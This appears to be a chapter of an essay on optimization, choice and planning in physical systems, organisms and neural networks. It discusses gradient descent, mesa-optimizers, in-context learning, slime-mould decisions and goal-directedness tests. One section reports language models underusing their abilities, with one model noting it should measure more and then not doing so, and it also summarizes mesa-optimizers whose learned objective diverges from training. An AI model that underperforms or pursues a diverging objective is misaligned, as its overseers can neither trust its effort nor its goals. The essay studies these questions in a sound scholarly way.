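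## What does the optimizing when a neural network is trained and used?

The training of a neural network follows very nearly the same equation as the motion of a ball creeping through syrup. The network seems a better candidate for primitive intelligence than the ball because, once trained, it can recognize faces or write text, but anything that makes it a better candidate must come from something other than that equation.

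### One weight

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its error is (w − 3)². The slope of the error is 2(w − 3), and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 changes the weight by −0.1 times the slope. If the weight starts at 0, where the slope is −6, the first step takes it to 0.6. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, and the second step takes it to 1.08. Each step moves the weight a fifth of the remaining distance to 3.

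Now put a ball on a surface of the same shape, in a liquid that resists its motion. Newton's law gives

mass × acceleration = −slope − c × velocity,

where c measures how thick the liquid is. In thick syrup the drag balances the downhill pull almost immediately. The acceleration is then negligible, and the velocity is simply −slope/c. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* uses honey as its example of such a liquid.

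Gradient descent approaches this equation as its steps get smaller. If we count a step of size 0.1 as 0.1 units of time, the weight moves with velocity −slope during that step, as the ball does when c = 1. The only difference is that the ball's velocity changes continuously, while the weight's stays constant until the next step.

| | Position at time 0.1 | Position at time 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, steps of 0.1 | 0.600 | 1.080 |
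| Gradient descent, steps of 0.01 | 0.549 | 0.997 |
| Ball in syrup | 0.544 | 0.989 |

Some training methods work like a ball rolling through a thinner liquid. The heavy-ball method adds momentum, so each weight keeps some of its speed from earlier steps. It often descends faster, but it can overshoot and swing back. *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows that the heavy-ball equation becomes plain gradient descent as friction grows without limit.

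### Where the error surface comes from

The error (w − 3)² could come from a shop receipt. Suppose the network predicts the price of apples by multiplying their weight in kilos by w, and the only training example is a receipt for 1 kilo at 3 euros. If we add a second receipt, for 2 kilos at 7 euros, the total error becomes (w − 3)² + (2w − 7)², and the lowest point moves to w = 3.4. The surface therefore depends on which receipts somebody collected and on how somebody decided to score mistakes. A ball can roll down a valley that nobody made, but no error surface exists until people have chosen a task and a way to score it. (A potter also chooses the shape of a bowl, so this difference alone doesn't separate the network from every ball.)

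The ball and the network differ more in their results. Once w has reached 3.4, the network predicts that 5 kilos will cost 17 euros, though no receipt was for 5 kilos. The ball's final position can't be used to answer further questions. People train the network to reach the low point only because they want low error on purchases that are not among the receipts. A list of the two receipts would have no error on the training examples, but it wouldn't give a price for 5 kilos.

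### Optimized, or optimizing?

The claim that a network is intelligent because it finds a low error conflates three things: the training process, the trained network, and a search that the network may carry out when someone uses it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for separating them. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar items for those that score high on an objective function that the system itself explicitly represents.

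This definition concerns how a system works, while the working definition given earlier concerns where it ends up. The ball in syrup optimizes by the earlier definition but not by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because nothing in the ball or the bowl represents height as a score. A training program meets their definition because it contains a formula for the error and searches through possible weights. Two processes can therefore follow the same equation even though only one is an optimizer in this stricter sense.

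Training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, much as a designer optimizes a bottle cap to keep water in. But the trained classifier is usually not an optimizer itself, because it doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph. Its output also no longer depends on the training objective, so changing the error formula after training would not change the labels.

However, a network could contain a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that produced it the base optimizer. Their examples include TreeQN, a network designed to search through a tree of possible futures. They argue that training could also produce a search that nobody built in, if searching helped with the task. The network's objective could then differ from the one used in training. For example, if every door in the training mazes is red, a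 network trained to reach doors may search for red things instead, and the difference will show only in a maze with blue doors.

In 2019, learned search of this kind was mostly hypothetical. The best-known evidence that it happens concerns how language models learn from examples in their input.

### A gradient step inside a network

If a prompt gives a language model a few English words with their French translations and then another English word, the model will often supply the French. Its weights don't change while it does this. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Guo and Schölkopf plot a related effect in small language models reading ordinary web text. The models' average error in predicting the next word falls as they read further, quickly at first and then more slowly.

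*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, carry out gradient descent on the examples in their input. A transformer's attention layers compare the current item with the other items in the input and add up information from them, giving more weight to closer matches.

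Suppose the input contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks what goes with 3. One way to answer is to fit a rule y = Wx by gradient descent, starting at W = 0. If the error is half the average squared mistake, one step with a step size of 0.4 changes W by

0.4 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4)/2 = 2,

so the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. A simplified attention layer can get the same answer without ever calculating W. It multiplies the 3 by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these as weights for the outputs: 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Scaled by 0.2, this is again 6. The layer has done the same multiplications and additions in a different order.

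It also makes the same mistakes. If the examples were 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the layer would output 12, because a step size that suited the first inputs is too large for these.

Von Oswald and colleagues worked out a set of weights by hand that would make a layer perform one step of gradient descent, then tested whether training produces the same weights. They trained a single simplified layer on a stream of random problems, each with ten examples of a linear rule in ten variables. Its predictions agreed closely with those of one gradient step, and both got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After a correction for scale, the trained weights matched the hand-derived ones, and an average of the two sets worked just as well. Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms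 the inputs between steps.

This is strong evidence that training can produce a network that performs the equivalent of a gradient step, and von Oswald and colleagues call their networks mesa-optimizers. That label is debatable under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the single layer calculates a weighted sum but never calculates the error that the sum reduces. The evidence also comes from small networks trained only on regression problems, a limit that von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge.

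### Do language models do it?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, accept that some transformers can imitate gradient descent but doubt that this explains real language models, which learn from ordinary text, not long series of regression problems. The hand-made solution also requires more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, a far higher share than in LLaMa-7B, the language model they examined.

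Their best argument is that the order of the examples in a prompt affects a model's predictions, whereas ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions changed considerably, and by more than when they trained the model on the examples with methods that do depend on order. In another test, they used gradient descent to retrain the model to sort news articles by topic. Its accuracy was 42 per cent after training on eight examples and 69 per cent after 512, and the latter was comparable to what it achieved with a few examples in its prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize a familiar task from the examples and rely on what it already learned in training.

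The order test rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not a looser resemblance. Retraining the whole model, or one part of one layer, is only a rough substitute for a small learner hidden inside it, and Shen and colleagues say they could not search all the parts where one might be.

Later work has extended the mathematics without settling the question. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer block as a particular small change to its weights. To illustrate with single numbers in place of matrices, suppose a weight of 2 multiplies a signal of 1, and the prompt raises the signal to 1.5. The output rises from 2 to 3. Changing the weight to 3 without the prompt would produce the same output.

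Dherin and colleagues say that the hardware never carries out this change of weights. The equivalence holds for any prompt and even for a network with random, untrained weights. They also show that successive changes take the form of gradient descent, but add that one can write any series of changes in that form by choosing a suitable error function. The theorem alone is therefore not evidence that a network contains an optimizer. Their comparison with real retraining is more relevant because it suggests that the implied changes follow the task, at least for simple regression. Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the theorem to more realistic transformer blocks in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*. They also tested it on simple regression and left large models for future work.

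In-context learning may also be several different processes. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of symbols from sources in which the chance of each next symbol depends only on the current one. When the training data came from a few sources, the network learned to identify which source had produced a sequence and use the probabilities it had memorized for that source. When there were many sources, it learned to find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what followed. In the sequence A B A C A B A, for example, B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the network would give B a probability of about two thirds of coming next.

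When trained on an intermediate number of sources, the network first learned to count and could handle sources it had not been trained on. As training continued, its error on the training sources fell further, but it switched to memorized probabilities and lost this general ability. Unlike a ball rolling downhill, a network can become less capable as it gets closer to the minimum.

Von Oswald and colleagues had suggested that counting of this sort may be a special case of gradient descent. Recognizing a memorized source is harder to describe that way. In 2026 the idea that each layer performs one gradient step remained a "still-debated hypothesis", according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), and the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls the mechanism of in-context learning an open question. So small networks can learn to optimize, while it is uncertain how much of what large language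 models do works like this. (Some networks also show signs of look-ahead, which is a matter for the discussion of planning.)

### A single pass and a loop

Flint doesn't count a network that classifies images in a single pass as an optimizing system, because it can't repair a disturbance to its calculation. If someone overwrites the values for a photograph of a cat with those for a dog halfway through, the remaining layers process the new values and output "dog". The calculation then ends, with no later step at which the network could compare the label with the photograph and correct it. A small change may well not affect the label, because many slightly different patterns lead to the same one, but the network doesn't repair the change the way Flint's square-root program does.

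A language model that produces one word in a single pass is in the same position as the classifier. But if people connect the model to tools and let it act repeatedly, it can, for example, write a program, run a set of tests, read the error messages and revise the program until the tests pass. If someone deletes a line in the meantime, the next test fails and the model can put the line back. The system tends to move from many possible faulty versions towards the few that pass. The model, the tests and the computer that runs them optimize together, and they do so only if the model is good enough to correct its errors.

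*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes a system of this kind that looked for better ways to train language models. The agent changed one feature of the training method at a time, ran the experiment and combined the changes that helped. Combining two of them, to normalization and weight decay, gave nearly the sum of their separate improvements, and the agent's modified methods beat two established ones, AdamW and Muon, throughout training. This is clearly a search through alternatives guided by a score, and it happens while the agent's own model is in use. Gradient descent had earlier produced that model, and every experiment the agent ran involved more training, so optimization occurred at three levels. The work doesn't test robustness, because nobody disturbed the agent to see whether it would recover.

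### Learning without a learner

In his history of mindless learning, Browning writes that many Enlightenment philosophers believed people learn by reasoning, as when a geometry student sees why a result must hold. David Hartley, David Hume and James Mill thought that much human learning was more like animal training, in which repetition and reward link one thing with another. Browning gives the example of a cat that runs to the kitchen when it hears a can opener or anything similar, which it could have learned to do without reasoning.

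Adam Smith and Charles Darwin extended the idea beyond the individual. In Smith's account of markets, prices and production adjust to one another through many exchanges between strangers, none of whom plans the result. In Darwin's account of evolution, species come to fit their surroundings without anyone trying to make them fit.

Natural selection is an older example of optimization without foresight. Suppose half the beetles in a population are 1 cm long and half are 3 cm, and the long ones leave one and a half times as many offspring. If the offspring resemble their parents, 60 per cent of the next generation will be long, and the average length will rise from 2 to 2.2 cm. This increase equals the variance in length (1) multiplied by the slope of relative fitness (0.2 per centimetre). Gradient descent also multiplies a slope by a step size, and in selection the variance plays the part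 of the step size. If every beetle were 2 cm long, the variance would be zero, and selection could not change the average length however much being longer helped.

Frank (2025), in *The Price Equation Reveals a Universal Force–Metric–Bias Law*, writes natural selection, gradient descent, Adam and many other methods in one general form, as a slope multiplied by a rescaling factor, plus terms for noise and for momentum and similar effects. He says this is a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. So, like the equation that mechanics shares with optimal control, the shared form can't show that the processes share any degree of intelligence.

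Selection also cannot favour a feature for how useful it will be after ten further changes. Browning notes that evolution can only build on what it has already produced, so dinosaurs could evolve into birds but could not plausibly have evolved into octopuses. Gradient descent is similarly limited to the slope at the current weights.

Such processes can still produce very capable things. A newly hatched cuckoo gets all the food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, though it surely doesn't understand why this works. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". He saw the same idea in Darwin and in Alan Turing, who showed that a machine can do arithmetic by following simple rules without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that comprehension develops gradually out of such competences, so he would not have accepted a sharp line between the cuckoo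 and a person. But if competence can exist without comprehension, as he argued, then low error on a task is evidence of competence at that task, and we need other evidence for comprehension.

Browning suggests some possible evidence of this kind. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played some 30 million practice games before it made move 37 in their second game. People learn with far fewer failures, he argues, because they can simulate a dangerous attempt instead of making it, see that some attempts can't succeed, and learn from what others tell them. He expects that machines could acquire similar skills. On this view, avoiding most of the trials is the mark of minded learning, and AlphaGo's training fell far short of that even though its result was superb.

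### Does the intelligence belong to the designers?

One objection to calling any of this primitive intelligence is that the intelligence came from the people who built the system. They chose the task, the error formula, the network's structure and the examples, and for language models, people also wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues say the bottle cap's optimizer was the person who designed it, and one could say the same of a trained network.

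An important difference is that the designer of a bottle cap considers possible shapes and picks one, while the designers of a network set up a process that finds the weights. They often can't explain afterwards how those weights work. None of AlphaGo's programmers could have beaten Lee Sedol, so the moves that beat him can't have come from them in the way that the cap's shape came from its designer.

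Who has an ability now also doesn't depend on where it came from. If parents and teachers chose every book a child read, the child is still the one who understands the books. If abilities belonged to whatever produced them, human intelligence would belong to natural selection, even though natural selection doesn't understand anything.

This reply works much better for the trained network than for the training process. Gradient descent applies the same rule whatever the examples are, and the people who supply the examples and the error formula determine whether it produces anything useful. The objection is therefore largely right about the training process, but to judge the network we have to look at what it can do, including on problems its designers never thought of.

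## What makes an outcome a choice?

A trained network can find a winning move in Go, but that doesn't settle whether it chooses the move. Under the working definition given earlier, a system makes a choice when more than one outcome is open to it, something in it represents the alternatives or their value, and changing that evaluation changes the outcome.

Here, an outcome is open if the system could produce it in the same surroundings, given a different internal state. A bus can go either way at a fork, depending on how the driver steers, while a tram's direction is set by the track switches. A state stands for an alternative if it varies with some feature of that alternative and can be wrong about it, as a diner can wrongly expect the soup to be good. The third condition excludes opinions that don't affect the outcome. If a taxi passenger has firm views about the best route but never tells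 the driver, the route isn't her choice.

A ball rolling in a bowl with two dips doesn't choose between them. Its starting point determines which dip it reaches, and nothing inside it represents how deep either one is. A lump of lead hidden in the ball could make it veer, but the lead wouldn't represent the dips either.

### Spiders, pupils and a coasting car

Philosophers widely agree that intentional actions are typically done for reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But if choosing required reasons that the chooser could reflect on, few animals would choose anything.

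Harry Frankfurt argued against setting the standard so high in *The Problem of Action* (1978). He wanted to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it, and he thought the same difference exists in spiders. A spider that walks across the floor moves its legs, but if a boy ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the movement merely happens to the spider. An explanation of the difference therefore can't rely on abilities that spiders lack. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of teaching notes, uses this argument against Donald Davidson's view that intention is the mark of action, then asks whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. If they do, the argument fails against Davidson but still works against accounts that demand reflection.

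Frankfurt's own answer was guidance. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. He is still guiding the car, because he is ready to step in. While he does nothing, the car moves exactly as a ball would, so the difference lies in what would happen if something went wrong. Guidance also has to come from the agent, not just from part of it. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which serves a purpose, but Frankfurt denied that the person widens them.

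*Primitive agency and natural norms* (Burge, 2009) extends agency further, to single-celled organisms. A paramecium swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface. Because the whole organism coordinates this movement, Burge counts swimming as something the paramecium does. The norms in his title are standards of success that apply to an organism whether or not it can appreciate them. On this view, an organism can have agency without representing anything.

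Frankfurt and Burge make a good case that a system can act without reflecting. But the second condition is stricter than Burge's requirements for action, so choice as defined here is narrower than action. For example, a paramecium may act by swimming without choosing where to go.

Frankfurt also raised a difficulty for the first condition. In a 1969 paper, he imagined that a man called Black wants Jones to do something and will make him decide to do it if Jones seems about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never interferes. Jones seems to have chosen, although he couldn't have done anything else. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that this example is incompatible with Frankfurt's later account of action as guidance. The two are certainly in tension, since guidance depends partly on being able to step in, and Black has made sure that Jones can't.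 We can repair the first condition simply by asking which outcomes would be open to Jones's own deliberation if nobody interfered with it, and there is more than one.

### Blueprints and missiles

The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, divides optimization processes into two clusters. In selection, a process generates or tries many candidates, compares them, and keeps the best. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile steers towards a result in a single world, where it can't undo its actions. *Control vs Selection*, another author's commentary on the distinction, illustrates selection by describing an imaginary device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back, so that the user could find the target by trying one place after another. Demski says he has no precise formal statement of the difference.

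Demski drew the distinction between selection and control in response to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an internal search. This requirement excludes all controllers as well as bottle caps, and Demski objects that some controllers are much more powerful than a bottle cap.

Choice doesn't coincide with either selection or control. Natural selection compares candidates, in the sense that some leave more offspring than others, but nothing in the process represents their value before they live or die. A controller might choose at every step if it compared where turning left and turning right would take it. People often combine selection and control. Someone building a house may select from several blueprints, but then builds only one house and has to deal with whatever goes wrong on the site.

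A thermostat controls temperature without comparing the outcomes of its options. Heating and not heating are both possible, because a different setting would produce a different result in the same room. The setting represents a temperature, so changing it easily gives the thermostat a new target. But the device only compares the present temperature with the setting. It doesn't represent what would happen if the heating came on or stayed off, so on a strict reading it fails the second condition.

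### When the ice gets slippery

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of agents, roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

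0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Heading right now gives

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

The cheese hasn't moved, but a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left to slide right. An experimenter can therefore change an action's effects, give the animal time to learn them, and see whether its behaviour changes. The animal needs that time because even a clever mouse would head the wrong way if the ice changed without warning for a single run.

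The same test works on a thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, and the room drops to 18°C when the setting is 20°C, the thermostat turns the cooler on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt, so by this test it isn't an agent. But if its engineers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count that system as an agent. They think simple devices get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

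They don't discuss a ball, but the test is easy to apply to one. Suppose a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl and presses a switch that lights a lamp. If the switch is rewired to ring a bell instead, the ball still rolls down, so it fails the test. Tilting the bowl would change the ball's path, but that changes the forces on the ball, not the effects of its movement. If the bowl is part of a toy whose designer wanted the lamp to light, the ball and designer together pass, because the designer would have built a different toy if the switch had rung a bell. A ball in a natural valley fails even when its history is included, because nothing put it there because of what it would do.

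*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can give two verdicts on the same situation. It finds an agent only if the modeller includes extra variables for the rules that connect things, such as how slippery the ice is. The verdict is also all-or-nothing. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure based on how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal. These objections weaken an automatic procedure for finding agents much more than they weaken the experiment with the ice, which anyone can carry out without drawing a diagram.

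### Two arms and no brain

Settling can explain how the slime mould prunes a ring, but researchers have also tested the organism on a harder task, the two-armed bandit problem. In this problem, named after the slot machine, a player has to find out which of two options gives more reward while collecting from them. Exploring reduces the total reward, but so does committing to the worse option too soon.

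Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, put a piece of slime mould between two strips of agar, each 31 mm long and divided into 1 mm blocks. Some blocks contained oats and others were blank, but the first block on both strips always contained food so that the slime mould would start exploring both. The piece was large enough to cover both strips at once. A camera took a picture every ten minutes for up to 48 hours, and the strip whose end the slime mould reached first counted as its choice.

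When the two strips were equally good, the slime mould explored both equally. When one had 4 food blocks and the other 8, it ended on the richer strip in the vast majority of trials, after exploring about seven blocks on each. It also preferred the richer strip when the numbers were 8 and 16 or 11 and 16, and when the food was in random positions, which often made the first few blocks better on the poorer strip. In the hardest version, both strips had eight food blocks but one had twice as much oat in total, and the slime mould explored about twelve blocks before committing. In every unequal pairing, it favoured the richer strip more often than chance would explain.

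Reid and colleagues then compared ten possible rules with the recorded movements. The best fit was a rule that explores each strip in proportion to the food blocks found there so far:

probability of moving right = R / (R + L),

where R and L are the numbers of finds on the right and left, each increased by one so that the rule works from the start. After three finds on the right and one on the left, the probability is 4/6, or about 67 per cent. A rule on which the organism simply moves towards food in the next block fitted much worse. This is good evidence that its past finds matter and not only what is in front of it. The rule can't be the whole story, though. It counts finds, and in the hardest version the strips had equal numbers of food blocks, so something must also register how much food each one contains.

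Both strips were clearly open to the organism, but it is less certain that anything inside it represents their value. R and L are numbers in a model, and the cell needn't contain such a tally. Reid and colleagues suggest a physical candidate in the cell's many small pulsing regions. A region pulses faster when it touches food, which stimulates its neighbours and draws fluid towards it. The history of finds could then persist in the pulsing and in the width of the tubes. But the experiment manipulated the food, not this internal record. To test the third condition directly, someone would have to slow the pulsing on the richer side without changing the food and see whether the organism switched to the poorer strip.

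So the slime mould probably makes choices in a modest sense, and is a far better candidate than the ball or the thermostat. The review *Continual decision-making dynamics across biological organisms* is more cautious and calls such behaviour "decision-like". Each piece of slime mould was tested only once, so Reid and colleagues attribute its efficient strategy to evolution rather than to learning from earlier tests.

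### Dice, words and action values

Randomness makes outcomes vary but doesn't involve evaluating them, so the slime mould's partly unpredictable movements don't by themselves show that it chooses. A die is also unpredictable, yet nothing in it stands for any of its six possible outcomes. A loaded die comes slightly closer to choosing, since moving the lead changes the odds, but the lead carries no information about what a six would be good for.

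Noise can still be useful to a system that does evaluate. Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki (2017), in *The role of noise in self-organized decision making*, added noise to an established model of the slime mould and argued that noise can help such a system respond to brief changes in its surroundings while its behaviour stays stable overall.

A language model produces each word using both scores and chance. The network gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program around the network draws one word at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast I had", and the only candidates are "eggs" with a score of 2, "toast" with 1 and "gravel" with −3. The formula raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities are about 73, 27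 and 0.5 per cent. If someone changes the network so that "toast" scores 3, the probability of "toast" rises to about 73 per cent and that of "eggs" falls to about 27.

Several words are possible, and the scores determine how likely each one is to be output. Unlike the lead in a loaded die, the scores also respond to context, so changing "breakfast" to "dinner" would change them all. But in a model that has only learned to predict text, a score represents how likely a word is to come next, not how good it would be to say it. "Gravel" gets a low score because people seldom write it there, so the scores evaluate the alternatives in a limited sense. After training with rewards, which developers use to make models helpful, the scores also reflect which answers earned approval, and the word "choice" fits better. The random draw contributes nothing to this evaluation, which remains even when users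 set the program to always output the word with the highest score.

Some reinforcement-learning agents meet all three conditions plainly. Imagine a warehouse robot at a junction whose program estimates the total reward that will follow each turn, 3.5 for left and 5 for right. It takes the higher and turns right. If an engineer changes the first number to 6, it turns left. (Many such programs also make an occasional random turn in order to explore, and those turns are no more choices of direction than a coin toss is.)

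Now suppose someone blocks the right-hand corridor, so that turning right earns only 1. If the robot is still learning, it might move its estimate a quarter of the way towards each new result. The estimate for right falls from 5 to 4 and then to 3.25, so on the third attempt the robot turns left. If its developers have frozen its learning, it keeps turning right forever. Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen policy generally fails their test, while the training process passes. The frozen robot still meets the three conditions for choice, because it compares two values and acts on the comparison, but it can no longer correct its estimates. Other reinforcement-learning networks go straight from observations to actions without calculating a separate value for each action, so one would have to look inside them for anything that meets the second condition.

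Language models fall somewhere between these cases. Their weights stay fixed in use, but a model that reads in its context that a command has stopped working can try another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the causal definition into a graded scale. On that scale, the thermostat neither adapts in this way nor has a model of outcomes, while language models do adapt but model outcomes only as correlations between prompts and responses.

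### Slacking at the block tower

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how far language models use the abilities they have in pursuit of a goal they have been given. A model that fails a task may simply be unable to do it, so a success rate alone can't answer this. They calculated

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

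In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10 per cent per measurement. A tower of two random blocks is 15 cm high on average. If a model could average 17 cm by measuring as well as it can, but its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. The team tested each model's measuring ability separately, then simulated the towers that measurements of that quality would produce. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, building towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and a combination of all these tasks.

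The team ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still didn't make full use of its abilities.

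These results concern older models and a single toy environment, and the team left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short, which conflicts with careful measuring. A low score is therefore compatible with choice, since a model that rates brevity highly and stops measuring for that reason would meet the three conditions, as would a person who does a dull job badly to go home early. We can't tell from the score whether a model did this or just lost track.

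To tell such cases apart, researchers also have to look inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved step by step through mazes drawn in text. The model did worse in larger and more crowded mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress.

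They then trained a second, small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. It recovered a blurred map, with the goal on average less than two squares from its true position. Of the moves that were wrong for the real maze, 58 per cent were right for the blurred map. This suggests that many errors came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, some wrong moves would be right for almost any map, since there are only four directions.

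A readable map is evidence for the second condition. To test the third, the team replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the agent was in another place. Replacing it in one layer, at the positions where they had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced it in all layers at once, and only at the words that describe the maze or just before the answer. Replacing everything at the words that describe the maze is close to showing the model a different maze, so it reveals little about which internal state determines the moves. The experiments were preliminary and do not show whether the model uses the map that the researchers can read.

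### The same laws for everything

A sceptic may reply that none of these distinctions matter, because computers and brains, like the ball, consist of matter that follows physical laws. Their exact state either determines what happens next or leaves it to chance, so no alternative is ever really open.

The first condition doesn't require an exception to physical law. A parked car can do 100 kilometres an hour, although nothing about its exact present state will make it move. When we say this, we hold the engine and the road fixed and let the position of the pedal vary. Similarly, a chess program with no randomness has thirty moves open if it would have played each of them given different scores. The bus can take more routes than the tram because it has a steering wheel, although both obey the same physical laws.

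*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) describes an ongoing debate about whether physical determinism can fully explain acts for which someone is responsible. Some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires cause our actions, which seems to leave the person who has them no role. Others hold that the agent itself is the cause, which leaves it unclear how an agent causes an action. The paper tries to combine the two views by proposing a higher level of organization that has its own laws and acts on the physical level through feedback.

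They also raise a problem that applies to the third condition. Nobody can change a belief without changing the brain activity that realizes it, or a robot's estimate without changing the electric charges that store it, so no experiment could show that the estimate was a further cause in addition to the charges. But the third condition requires only that the physical state that carries the evaluation affects the outcome. Describing that state as an estimate is still informative, because a robot that stored the same number magnetically would make the same turn. Similarly, a key opens a lock because of its shape, even though the metal does the pushing, and a key of the same shape in another metal would open it too.

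Moral responsibility may well need something stronger. Ohmura and colleagues distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts. They say that philosophers who discuss free will usually mean the last. Someone who agrees can accept that the warehouse robot chose to turn right and still think it absurd to blame the robot.

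## What makes behaviour planned?

By the working definition given earlier, a system plans when it uses a model of consequences to compare sequences of steps before taking them. A warehouse robot that picks the corridor with the higher stored estimate is choosing, but not planning if it has no information about where either corridor leads. The most visible result of planning is that a system will take detours. A driver who wants to go south may first go two miles north to reach a motorway. She accepts being farther from her destination for a few minutes because she knows where the motorway goes.

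This suggests testing whether the system accepts a worse state now because a model of consequences predicts a better one later. The test requires evidence of what caused the temporary decline, beyond the observation that the system got worse and then better.

Water doesn't take a detour through a worse state to reach a better one. A stream that runs into a hollow stays there until the hollow fills, even if the rim is only a few centimetres high and there is a deep valley on the other side. Once someone has filled the tube of a siphon, water climbs over the edge of the tank before it runs down outside, but the total energy of the water falls the whole time. This is because each litre that leaves the lower end has the same effect as moving a litre from the surface of the tank down to the outlet. "Worse" therefore has to mean worse by the measure that governs the whole system, not by the height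 of one part.

### Over the ridge by luck

Simulated annealing is a computer method named after the slow cooling that lets a metal settle into a well-ordered state. The program proposes a small random move and accepts it if it leads downhill. If the move leads uphill by an amount Δ, the program accepts it with probability

e^(−Δ/T),

where T, the "temperature", starts high and slowly falls.

The bowl described at the start has a shallow dip at a height of −0.71, a deep one at −1.31, and a ridge between them at about 0.01. At a temperature of 0.2, the program accepts a jump from the bottom of the shallow dip to the top of the ridge about once in 36 attempts. It accepts the climb of 1.32 from the deep dip only about once in 700 attempts. The program leaves the shallow dip much more easily than the deep one, so as the temperature falls it will probably end up in the deep one.

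The rule uses only the height of the proposed position, so the chance of getting to the top of the ridge is one in 36 whether or not there is a deeper dip beyond it. When the program does climb out of a fairly good position and reach a better one, an observer would see it do what a planner would do.

We can tell a planner from the annealing program by changing what lies beyond the ridge. Suppose someone fills the deep dip with clay up to the level of the ridge. A planner that knows about the clay will stay where it is, while the annealing program will climb as often as before. Similarly, if the driver has read that the motorway is closed but still heads north every morning, she is following a habit rather than planning her route.

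### A force towards open futures

A physicist and a mathematician, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical principle that seems to produce detours. It pushes a system towards states from which many different futures are possible. The force is

F(X₀, τ) = T ∇S(X, τ), taken at X = X₀,

where X₀ is the present state, T sets the strength of the force, and ∇S is the direction and rate in which S increases fastest. S measures the variety of paths open to the system over the next τ seconds:

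S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X) d(path).

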